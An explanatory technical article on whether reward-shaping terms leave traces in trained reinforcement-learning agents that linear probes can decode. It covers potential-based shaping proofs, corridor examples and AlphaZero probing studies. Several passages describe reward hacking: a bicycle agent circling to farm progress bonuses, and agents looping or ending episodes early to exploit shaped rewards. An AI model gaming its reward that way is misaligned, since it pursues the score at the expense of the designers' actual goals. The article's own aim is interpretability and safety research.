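# Probing trained agents for decodable traces of reward shaping

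## Reward shaping, trained agents and linear probes

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score that defines the task is often hard to learn from, since it may arrive only at the end of a long run of actions. Designers therefore add rewards and penalties along the way that encode what they already know about how the task should go, a practice called reward shaping. After training, the program usually runs without any reward. Researchers have mostly not tested whether the added rewards and penalties could still be recovered from its inner workings.

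### An agent in a maze

A simple example is a maze on a grid, with a mouse in one cell and a piece of cheese in another. The mouse is the agent, the part of the system that picks actions, here one step up, down, left or right. The state is the whole situation at a given moment, including the layout of the walls and the positions of the mouse and cheese. At each step the agent receives an observation. In this maze the observation is a picture of the entire grid, so it contains the full state, but in many other tasks it contains only part. The agent gets a reward of 1 on reaching the cheese and 0 on every other step. One run from start to finish is an episode. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network trained on similar mazes with cheese and found channels inside it whose values track where the cheese is.

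The learning algorithm tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent fifteen steps away and 0.84 to an agent seventeen steps away. Discounting alone therefore favours the shorter route. The survey also offers an interpretation of γ in which 1 − γ is the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

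A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In modern systems, a neural network usually computes it. This policy network takes an observation and outputs a probability for each action, and its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine which observations lead to which probabilities. Many algorithms also train a critic, a network that predicts the return from the current state. For a mouse fifteen steps from the cheese and walking straight there, a good critic outputs 0.86. The policy and critic can be parts of one network. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021), for instance, they are two output heads that share most of the network's weights.

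### Three ways to add what the designer knows

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the standard setup, in which the designer adds a shaping term F to the task reward R, trains the agent on R + F, and evaluates it on R alone.

Suppose the designer of the maze gives the mouse a reward of 0.05 for every step that brings it closer to the cheese. To write this bonus, the designer has to know where the cheese is and choose a measure of distance. Straight-line distance is easy to compute but misleading wherever the route bends around a wall. Distance along the corridors is accurate, but computing it means solving the maze first. The choice of measure therefore reflects how much the designer knew or was willing to work out.

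An approach bonus can also go wrong if steps away from the cheese carry no penalty, because the mouse can shuffle back and forth and collect 0.05 every second step. With γ = 0.99 and no limit on episode length, that loop has a discounted return of about 2.5, whereas walking straight to cheese fifteen steps away returns about 1.6, including bonuses. Bahrpeyma recounts a well-known case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for progress and the agent learned to circle, collecting the bonus repeatedly without reaching its goal. Potential-based shaping, which has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state, was the theoretical answer to this failure.

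A penalty per step, say 0.01, expresses the designer's preference for speed and contains no information about where the cheese is. At this rate, reaching the cheese is worth a hundred steps. The designer could have created almost the same incentive without any shaping term, by using discounting instead. With no discounting and a penalty of 0.01, the fifteen-step route is worth 0.85 and the seventeen-step route 0.83. Discounting at 0.99 with no penalty gives nearly the same values. Two designers can therefore write different reward functions and train their agents under much the same pressure, and someone who later examines the networks may have no way to tell which designer wrote which function.

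A termination rule can act as a penalty even though it adds no number to the reward. Suppose the episode ends when the mouse steps into a pit. By the survey's definition, an agent earns zero after reaching a terminal state, so a mouse that falls in when it is fifteen steps from the cheese forgoes a return of 0.86. The designer doesn't set the size of this penalty, which grows as the mouse gets nearer to the cheese. If the designer also penalises each step, ending the episode early can become an advantage. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the fifteen-step walk yields 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 before discounting, while a pit in the next cell yields −0.1, so an agent that maximises return will step into the pit. The rule also doesn't show whether the designer considered the mistake final or thought that continuing the episode would waste computing time.

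The benefit of a shaping term during training is not a clear guide to how much it changes the finished agent. Generals.io is an online strategy game with long matches. Zero v3, an earlier leading program for the game, used potential-based shaping, and its developers reported that the shaped agent won 71.9% of games against an unshaped one. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a successor that reached superhuman play using only the win-or-loss reward. In a side experiment with four runs per condition, the shaped runs led by 150 Elo points (a measure of playing strength) after 24 hours of training and by 90 after 48. The gap may keep narrowing with more training. Equal playing strength would not make the networks the same internally, however, and it might then be hard to tell from behaviour alone which agent had been shaped.

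### How reward reaches the weights

The mouse never receives any of these numbers. A standard policy network computes action probabilities from observations, and the reward is not among its inputs. The reward goes to the learning algorithm, which uses it to change the weights. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), which trained a single network to output both a policy and a value estimate, gives the usual form of the update to the policy:

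(g_t − v_θ(h_t)) ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | h_t)

Here θ stands for the weights, h_t for the observations so far, and a_t for the action the agent took. The gradient on the right shows which way to change the weights to make that action more probable given those observations. The bracket on the left compares g_t, an estimate of the return that followed, with v_θ(h_t), the critic's prediction. The algorithm makes the action more likely if the estimate is higher than the prediction, and less likely if it is lower.

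Suppose the mouse turns left at a fork and the return is 0.86, where the critic had predicted 0.50. The bracketed term is 0.36, and the update makes a left turn at that fork more probable. If a shaping bonus had added 0.05 to the return, the term would have been 0.41. In this formula, the shaping bonus changes how far the policy weights move after a given action, and sometimes whether they move forwards or backwards along a line. That line depends on the observation, the action and the current weights. Over millions of steps these differences add up to a different network, partly because an agent that behaves differently visits and learns from different states. Any trace of the shaping term in a standard policy network must have arisen through this process.

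The shaping term F affects the critic more directly than the policy network. The critic is trained to predict the return on R + F, so its target includes F. The policy network only has to favour the right actions, and many different shaping terms favour the same ones. Where the two share weights, activations that the policy uses may carry information about F simply because it helps the critic predict its target. Finding this information in a shared layer therefore does not show that the policy relies on it.

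*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, draws a stronger conclusion from the same mechanics. It argues that in policy-gradient training, which includes the update above, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the trained agent will not in general pursue reward itself. The essay bases this on the form of the algorithms and reports no measurements, and it allows that some agents could come to value reward. On this view, a step cost of 0.01 might give the mouse a strong tendency towards short routes without leaving anything in the network that corresponds to the number 0.01 or to the idea of a cost. A search for the shaping term would then find nothing, even though the term had changed the network.

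Some agents take past rewards as input. The survey describes one such design for bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The agent updates its internal estimate from the history of observations, actions and rewards. Such an agent could infer a shaping term from the rewards it receives while running, so its weights would not need to hold any trace of the term. An ordinary policy network is therefore better suited to testing what training leaves behind.

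### Activations and linear probes

The policy network takes a picture of the maze as input, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. In a layer with 256 units, each position of the mouse yields a vector h of 256 activations, and it is hard to tell by looking at them what, if anything, they represent.

A linear probe is a simple way to find out whether a particular quantity can be predicted from them. It has the form

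ŷ = w·h + b

where w is a list of 256 coefficients, one for each activation, b is a single constant, and ŷ is the probe's estimate of a quantity that the researcher has chosen, such as the number of steps to the cheese. To fit it, the researcher runs the trained agent through many positions, records h each time, works out the true distance, and picks the w and b that make the average squared error smallest. For a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether the next cell is a pit, the probe can count positive values of w·h + b as yes. The agent's own weights stay fixed throughout. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) follows this procedure, training one linear layer on frozen representations, and one of its targets is the reward observed in a given state. Its rationale is that predicting the immediate reward is like predicting value with a very small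 discount factor. A shaping term could serve as a target in just the same way.

A probe with 257 adjustable numbers can fit accidents of its training data, so only its performance on held-out states counts. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, trained probes on 106,600 transitions and tested them on a separate 25,700. Two consecutive positions of the mouse are nearly the same picture, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the probe is tested on data nearly identical to its training data. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State*, avoids this by splitting the data 70 to 30 by episode, so that no episode appears in both sets. For the maze, holding out entire mazes would be stricter still.

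A raw score also means little without knowing how well a guess would do. Allchin reports how far a probe's accuracy exceeds that of always naming the most common answer, and also computes what share of the possible improvement the probe achieves:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

If the most common answer is right 60% of the time and the probe is right 80% of the time, recovery is 0.5.

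A good score on held-out states shows that a linear formula can extract the information from the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that one has to consider carefully what can be concluded from this. The picture of the maze already contains the mouse, the cheese and the walls, so distance to the cheese might be decodable even from a network trained without an approach bonus. A claim about shaping therefore needs at least a comparison with a matched agent trained without the bonus.

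### The question and the direct evidence

The question is whether an agent's activations contain recoverable information about the shaping terms and termination rules used in training, and about the beliefs and wishes behind them. This matters partly for AI safety. Some proposals for safer AI would confine a system to a narrow domain and keep it ignorant of people, on the view that a system that knows little about humans is less able to manipulate them. The natural way to try this is to filter the training data. But people also write the reward function, and a step cost or a forbidden cell is slight evidence of what its author cared about. If training copies such evidence into the weights, then some information about people gets past the filter through reward shaping, though perhaps very little. An outside researcher with labelled data may also be able to decode information that the system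 itself has no means of using.

Few experiments address this directly. In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, Wichers (2020) trained agents in a small grid world where a simulated human, once angry, takes apples from the agent. The agent lost reward when this happened in one condition but not in the other. Wichers then used probes to predict from the agents' activations whether the human's preferences were satisfied. The probes reached an AUC of 0.93 for the penalised agents and 0.79 for the unpenalised ones, where AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The probes were small neural networks, which are more flexible than linear probes.

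The other comparison, by Allchin, uses potential-based shaping. The agents had to keep track of a hidden state, such as whether the number of 1s in a sequence so far was even or odd, and the potential was the best achievable chance of success from that state. On the even-or-odd task, linear probes for the hidden state beat the majority guess by 0.30 in shaped agents and by 0.01 to 0.20 in unshaped ones, depending on the learning algorithm and on how it assigned credit to earlier actions. On a task that required counting in threes, the figures were 0.35 with shaping and 0.02 to 0.34 without, so the best unshaped agents nearly matched the shaped ones. Shaping may have helped mainly by helping the agents learn the task, since agents that learned it better would also track the state better. Wichers and Allchin both probed for a fact about the environment, and neither fitted a probe to the penalty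 or the potential itself, so the evidence on the central question is largely indirect.

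## What a shaping term should leave in a network

Theory predicts that potential-based shaping will leave an exact trace in the critic but none in a fully trained policy. The traces of other bonuses, penalties and termination rules are harder to predict because their effect on the policy depends on which choices the agent faces.

### Why a potential cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, for any potential Φ, does not change which policies are optimal. They also found that potentials they built from distances and subgoals cut learning time substantially.

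The proof is short. Suppose the agent passes through states s_0, s_1, …, s_N. The first step earns a shaping reward of γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0). The second earns γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1), which discounting turns into γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1). The two terms in Φ(s_1) cancel, the same happens at every later step, and only the two ends of the sum survive:

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

If Φ is zero where the episode ends, the first term on the right disappears. It also disappears if the episode never ends, provided that Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, because γ^N shrinks towards zero. That leaves −Φ(s_0), which the agent's actions can't change. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the analogy with potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another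 doesn't depend on the path.

The same argument works from any state along the way. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under some policy, and Q(s, a) the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both:

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better that action is than what the policy does on average in s. Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, so it cancels in the subtraction. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) states these identities for all policies, including bad ones, so they hold throughout training.

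The policy update scales each change to the weights by the return minus the critic's prediction. If the algorithm uses the full return to the end of the episode, shaping lowers that return by Φ(s). An accurate critic's prediction also falls by Φ(s), so the difference stays the same, and the weights of a separate policy network change as they would without shaping.

### A corridor of four cells

As an example, suppose an agent can step forwards or backwards along a corridor with cells s0, s1, s2 and s3 and a goal just beyond s3. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The designer sets the potential Φ to −0.1 times the number of steps to the goal. The values below are for an agent that walks straight to the goal. In the last row, a penalty of 0.04 per step replaces the potential.

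| | s0 | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential Φ | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Value, no shaping | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Value, with the potential | 1.129 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Value, with the step cost | 0.591 | 0.702 | 0.824 | 0.96 |

The third row is the second minus the first, and adding up the discounted rewards gives the same numbers. For example, the step from s2 to s3 earns 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.2 = 0.11, and the step into the goal earns 1 + 0.1 = 1.10, so the value of s2 is 0.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 1.10.

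Stepping backwards from s1 provides a check on the advantages. Without shaping, that action is worth 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656, which is 0.154 less than going forwards. With the potential, it earns −0.06 immediately and is worth 0.956 in total, again 0.154 less than going forwards. Shaping changes neither the best policy nor the return lost by each mistake.

Shaping does change the values the critic must learn. Unshaped values climb from 0.729 to 1 along the corridor, whereas the shaped ones stay between 1.10 and 1.129 and are equal in the last two cells. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) considers the extreme case, in which the designer already knows the optimal value of every state and uses it as the potential. Each optimal action then earns a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action earns less, so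 an accurate critic of the optimal policy outputs zero everywhere. Its output contains none of the solution that the designer supplied through the potential. The trace of a good potential can thus be an absence of structure in the critic's output, which bears on how well a probe could decode Φ from a shaped agent.

### Shaping as a set of starting guesses

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves the equivalence for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step. The proof compares a learner that receives the shaping reward as well as the task reward with one that receives only the task reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry of its table.

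Suppose the two tables have changed by the same amounts so far, and both learners now experience the same step. The shaped learner's correction includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because its reward does. The other learner's correction includes the same two terms because its estimates started higher, by Φ(s′) for the next state, which the update multiplies by γ, and by Φ(s) for the current state, which the update subtracts. The corrections are equal, so the tables keep changing by the same amounts. If the learners choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as almost all do, they also behave identically.

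Yet the learners' finished tables differ, even though both designers supplied the same information and both learners acted the same way throughout. With enough training, the shaped learner's entries approach Q − Φ and the other learner's approach Q, so only the shaped learner's trained entries contain the potential. In entries that the agent never tried, the shaped learner still has its original guess, without Φ, while the other learner still has Φ. Whether a table contains the potential therefore depends on how the information entered and on where the agent went.

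Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping is equivalent to initializing the Q-values with the potential for tabular learners, and left continuous states as an open problem. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence for neural networks, where correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

### How the episode ends

The cancellation leaves γ^N Φ(s_N) when an episode stops in a state with a non-zero potential, and the agent's actions affect where it stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward for any γ above 10/99.

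The remedy is to set Φ to zero in the state where an episode ends, even if it ends only because time ran out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) instead describes a form of shaping that keeps non-zero potentials at the end, giving up the guarantee to speed up learning more. The paper's reason is that a final potential of zero gives all episodes that miss the goal the same return, however close they came. The potential can show in the behaviour of an agent trained this way, so anyone looking for a trace has to check how the training code handled the ends of episodes.

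A constant penalty per step is closely related to a potential. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to using the constant potential c/(γ − 1), except on entering a terminal state. With c = −0.04 and γ = 0.9, that potential is 0.4. In a task that never ended, the penalty would lower every value by 0.4 without affecting any decision.

Because the corridor ends, a proper potential would drop from 0.4 to zero at the goal and subtract 0.4 from the reward for the last step. The step penalty subtracts only 0.04, and the difference of 0.36 acts as a bonus for ending the episode. Penalizing each step by 0.04 therefore creates the same advantages as giving a bonus of 0.36 for finishing by any route, and the trained policy would not show which of the two the designer used.

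### When a penalty changes the policy

The step penalty lowers the value of s0 from 0.729 to 0.591, but the agent still walks to the goal because it has no better option. Suppose s0 also had a second exit that gave a reward of 0.65 and ended the episode. Without the penalty, the agent would still walk to the goal, since 0.729 is more than 0.65. With the penalty, it would take the exit immediately, because the exit would return 0.61 and the walk only 0.591.

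The agents' choices at the exit reveal the per-step penalty only if the exit's reward is between about 0.631 and 0.729. Above that range both agents would take the exit, and below it neither would. An observer also learns little about the size of the penalty. With an exit reward of 0.65, any penalty above about 0.032 per step makes the agent leave, so an observer who saw it leave could not tell a penalty of 0.04 from one of 0.4.

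An exit can also reveal a mistake in potential shaping. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that potential shaping done with one discount factor is not guaranteed to preserve optimal policies under another, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next. Suppose the designer of the corridor leaves out γ and pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s), a flat 0.1 for each step towards the goal. This equals the correct shaping reward plus a penalty of 0.01 for each remaining step of distance. If the exit pays 0.70, the correctly shaped agent walks to the goal, as an unshaped one would. The incorrectly shaped agent leaves, because leaving is worth 1.10 under its reward and walking is worth 1.073.

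### Other bonuses and termination rules

A bonus that isn't potential-based changes the values and may or may not change the best policy. Suppose the designer adds b to the reward for each step towards the goal and subtracts nothing for a step away. At b = 0.2 the agent should still go to the goal, but above about 0.27 it does better shuttling between s2 and s3 for ever. The potential-based bonus gives the loop no advantage, because an agent starting from s2 collects 0.20 in shaping reward whether it shuttles for ever or walks to the goal (0.11 + 0.9 × 0.1).

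Jenner and colleagues, building on the 1999 result, show that for any bonus that is not potential-based, there is some environment and task reward for which it changes the set of optimal policies. This holds even when the designer can rule out some transitions in advance, as long as the agent could have a choice between the remaining next states. But a particular maze may not be one of those environments, so a non-potential bonus can leave the policy unchanged.

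Some methods change the prediction for the critic. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES, an algorithm that shrinks the shaping reward to zero by the end of training. The critic's final target then contains no shaping term, so any trace would have to be left over from earlier in training. Other methods let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must then correct for the potential whenever it chooses an action. The term no longer cancels out between actions, so a network trained to output Q-values should carry it in the differences between those values.

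Suppose the corridor's designer instead uses a termination rule, which ends the episode with no reward whenever the agent steps backwards. The best route never includes that step, so the values of all four cells under the best policy don't change. Only the value of the forbidden action changes, from 0.656 to 0 in s1. A penalty of 0.656 for stepping back from s1 would have the same effect, and the matching penalties for s2 and s3 would be 0.729 and 0.81. Values alone therefore can't distinguish the rule from these penalties, but the agent's experience might, because an agent whose episode ends at a boundary never learns anything about what lies beyond it, whereas a penalised agent carries on.

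For an agent that has finished training, the expectations are as follows.

| Term | Critic | Policy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based, zero at every ending | Shifts by −Φ(s) | Same | Same |
| Other bonus | Rises where the agent expects to collect it | Probabilities can shift; the best action changes if the bonus is large enough | Possible detours or loops |
| Penalty | Falls where the agent expects to pay it | Probabilities can shift; the best action changes only at close choices | Different only where a choice turns on it |
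| Termination rule | Changes little if the best route avoids the boundary | Lower probability of crossing, unless ending early pays | Avoidance, and no experience beyond the boundary |

### What a policy cannot reveal

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of a reward function one could recover, with unlimited data, from something computed from it, such as a policy. Two reward functions that lead to the same policy cannot be told apart from that policy alone, a limit known as partial identifiability.

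Exact Q-values determine the expected reward for every action, but not how the designer divided it among the action's random outcomes. The corridor has no randomness, so the reward for stepping from s2 to s3 in the shaped task is the Q-value of that step minus 0.9 times the value of s3, or 1.10 − 0.99 = 0.11. Someone who knows that the original task gives no reward for this step can identify the 0.11 as shaping. Without that knowledge, they can recover only the sum of the task reward and the shaping term.

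Policies reveal less about the reward. Skalse and colleagues analysed policies that choose actions at random, favouring those with higher advantages. Such a policy determines the reward function only up to potential shaping and the way reward is spread over an action's random outcomes. The result also covers policies trained with a bonus for randomness, which is common in practice. In the corridor, a policy that chooses this way with a typical amount of randomness (an inverse temperature of 10) steps backwards from s1 17.7% of the time with or without the potential, and 11.0% of the time with the step cost. So a step cost can change such a policy's action probabilities even where the best action stays the same, but a potential cannot.

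An optimal policy reveals even less about the reward, because it shows which actions are best but not by how much. The potential cannot be determined from it, and neither can the step cost unless an exit is placed where that cost changes the best action. Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the object itself, so no analysis of an exactly optimal policy's outputs can recover a potential, however much data the analyst has.

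That limit applies to the policy as a mapping from states to action probabilities. Two networks can compute the same mapping with quite different activations. The theorem therefore rules out recovering Φ from an ideal policy's choices. It leaves open whether a probe could find Φ in the network's activations, but gives no reason to expect it there.

### Why a real network may still carry the potential

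One reason is that the critic starts out wrong. Many algorithms judge an action by the immediate reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state, without waiting for the full return. If a new critic outputs zero everywhere, the shaped agent's first updates in s1 favour going forwards (a signal of 0.12) over going backwards (−0.06), while the unshaped agent gets zero for both. Once both critics are accurate, both agents get zero for going forwards and −0.154 for going backwards. In this kind of training, shaping moves the policy weights while the critic is wrong, which is also when it can speed up learning. Later updates push both networks towards the same behaviour, but they may reach it with different weights.

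Training also stops before the theory's assumptions hold. Müller and Kudenko tested this by adding a constant to the potential in every non-terminal state, which leaves the optimal policies and the designer's ranking of those states unchanged. On a grid with no task reward except at the goal, a tabular agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched its initial Q-values. They also trained networks with a potential based on speed on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Only two of the constants they tried produced agents that reliably solved the task. Potentials that are equivalent in theory can therefore produce very different agents after a realistic amount of training.

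Shaping also left a visible trace in Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments. With a cost of 1 per step and the constant that suited it, the agent in some runs got stuck returning to a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time. When time ran out there, the potential had risen from a large negative number to zero, which gave the agent a large shaping reward for being in the wrong place. With endless training, the agents should have found the goal and recovered. Müller and Kudenko did not see the problem in their network experiments, and they measured only performance. Their results therefore show that shaping can alter agents that have not finished training, but not what it leaves in the activations.

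Shaping can affect the policy more directly when the policy and critic share layers, since training the critic to predict V − Φ also changes the activations they share. This is an inference from how such networks learn, and it doesn't imply that the shared layer will track Φ more closely than a matched agent's would. In the corridor, the shaped critic doesn't have to distinguish the cells as much, so shaping could reduce the information about distance that the critic requires from the shared layer.

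Shaping could also leave a trace in how the agent chooses among equally good actions. The 1999 theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the set of optimal policies, but not which of them the agent learns. On an open grid, many routes to the goal are equally short, and a potential based on straight-line distance may steer early learning towards the diagonal ones. The trained agent could still favour those routes and be optimal. The ambiguity results avoid this case because they concern policies that give some probability to every optimal action.

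Finally, a potential changes which states the agent visits while learning. An agent drawn towards the goal spends less time in states far from it, so its network may be less accurate there than a matched agent's. This difference would be a trace of shaping, but we could infer little about the potential from it, because better initial value estimates or a few demonstrations could have led the agent to the same states.

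## Why decoding a shaping term does not show that it was used in training

Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe to the activations of a shaped maze agent, and the probe accurately predicts the potential Φ in held-out mazes. This result supports only one of the three claims needed to conclude that the designer's shaping term left a trace in the network.

A probe that beats suitable baselines supports the claim that Φ is decodable from the agent's activations. It does not show that the agent uses Φ, which depends on what the rest of the network does with those activations. To test this, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the agent's actions change too. The probe also does not show that the shaping term caused Φ to be decodable. That requires knowing what the activations would have been like without the term, and the direct way to find out is to train another agent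 without it.

An agent trained without shaping may well learn to compute its distance to the cheese and use it to navigate. If Φ is minus that distance, then Φ is decodable and the agent uses it, even though no shaping term caused it. Shaping can also make Φ decodable in a layer shared by the policy and the critic when only the critic uses it.

### How a probe can favour the unshaped agent

In the four-cell corridor, Φ rises from −0.4 to −0.1 as the agent approaches the goal. The unshaped critic's values also rise, from 0.729 to 1, while the shaped critic's values fall slightly, from 1.129 to 1.10. The correlation between Φ and the values V is

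r = Σ(Φ − Φ̄)(V − V̄) / √[Σ(Φ − Φ̄)² · Σ(V − V̄)²]

where the bars stand for averages over the four cells. For the unshaped critic this is 0.04515/√(0.05 × 0.04086), or about 0.999. For the shaped critic it is −0.00485/√(0.05 × 0.00056), or about −0.92.

A linear probe can have a negative coefficient, so its accuracy depends on r², which is 0.998 for the unshaped critic and 0.84 for the shaped one. A probe fitted to the critic's output would decode the potential Φ better from the agent trained without it. Noise in the critic would widen the gap, because the shaped values all lie within 0.029 of each other and the best-fitting probe multiplies them by about −8.6, compared with 1.1 for the unshaped values. An error of 0.01 in the shaped critic's output becomes an error of about 0.09 in the estimate of Φ, which is nearly the difference in Φ between neighbouring cells.

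A probe can decode the potential from an unshaped critic because the designer chose a potential that resembles the value of each state, which that critic has to learn. Shaping removes most of this pattern from the critic's target. A step cost is even harder to detect this way. With a cost of 0.04, each value in the corridor is exactly 1.36 times the unshaped value, minus 0.4, so a linear probe does equally well on either critic, whatever quantity it is trained to predict.

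A hidden layer has hundreds of activations, and a probe might be able to predict the distance almost perfectly from those of either agent. The researcher would then get two high scores and still not know which agent had been trained with the shaping term.

### Chess concepts in a network trained on game results

Traditional chess programs judge positions with handwritten formulas. Stockfish 8 has separate terms for material (the pieces each side has), mobility, king safety, threats and other features. A designer shaping a chess-playing agent could use one of these terms as the potential. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for these terms in a network trained without them.

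DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, starting from random weights. At each move it ran a tree search guided by its network, and training adjusted the network to predict the move the search chose and the result of the game. The game's result was the only reward, and the training data included no human games.

McGrath and colleagues computed the Stockfish terms for positions from human games, fitted sparse linear probes on 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. They repeated this for each of the network's 20 blocks and at many points in training. Early in training, the probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score. From 64,000 training steps onwards, they predicted it from the tenth block with an r² above 0.75. The researchers also fitted a model that predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the result from the difference in piece counts, and the model's weights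 converged towards the conventional values of the pieces.

Someone who saw these results without knowing how DeepMind trained the network might have guessed that it received a bonus for capturing pieces. Presumably it learned to track material because having more pieces helps it win.

Later research suggests that the resemblance to human concepts is less complete than it had seemed. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do and that its games contain features absent from human games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their best probes detected strategic concepts with 80–85% accuracy in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to 50–65% by the fifteenth of 18 layers. McGrath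 and colleagues had found that accuracy for Stockfish's threat and material terms also peaked in early layers of AlphaZero and then dropped. They suggest that later blocks either discard such information after using it or encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A researcher who probed only the last layer for a shaping term could therefore miss it. But none of this later work makes it safer to infer that an agent was rewarded for material because material is decodable.

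### How often the task is enough

AlphaZero is a single system, so it doesn't show how often agents pick up such information from the task alone. Allchin's study of hidden automata gives a rough idea for very small tasks. Each automaton is a machine that moves between a few states as it receives symbols. The agent sees the symbols but not the state, chooses about half of the symbols, and earns a reward only if the machine finishes in an accepting state. Allchin trained agents on 153 randomly generated automata without shaping, then used linear probes to decode the state. Decoding counted as a failure if the recovery score was below 0.5, which means the probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state.

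Of these automata, 103 were permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. The effect of an early symbol never disappears in such a machine, so the agent has to keep track of the whole sequence. The probes failed on 86 of the 103, and on 20 of the other 50. The networks were large enough to track the state, since networks trained directly to predict it did so almost perfectly. Allchin tentatively suggests that random symbols later in the episode make the final reward nearly independent of an early action, which gives the learning algorithm little signal to learn from.

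On most of these 106 automata where decoding failed, the agents also failed at the task. Their median reward was 0.48 of the best achievable, and they reached 0.85 on only 2 of the 106. Across the whole set, agents reached 0.85 on 28 automata, and the state was decodable on 26 of those.

This matters for shaping because a potential is a function of the state. If an unshaped agent has mastered its task, its activations may well already contain the information needed to compute the potential. It is unknown how far this extends beyond automata with three to seven states. An agent can also perform poorly even when a probe can decode the state. On a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe beat the majority guess by 0.62, but the agent earned only 0.41 of the best achievable reward.

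### What the usual baselines rule out

As McGrath and colleagues point out, a network can lose or rearrange the information in its input but can't add to it. Since the picture of the maze already determines the distance to the cheese, a probe can only test whether the network has made Φ easier to extract. Fitting the same probe to the picture provides a raw-observation baseline for this test. In AlphaZero, each player's piece count was easy to read from the input, so decoding it from a later layer is no evidence of what the network computes.

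Random layers can also make a quantity easier to decode, because they combine the inputs in thousands of new ways, some of which happen to be useful. Fitting the probe to an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score comes from this effect. If the agent is built on a pretrained language model, the right baseline is that model before reinforcement learning. Allchin found that a linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, could already identify the state of a seven-state counter with 0.87 accuracy, compared with 0.14 for guessing.

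A high score can also come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predict a word's part of speech. As a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one random tag, used wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict those tags too. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the network.

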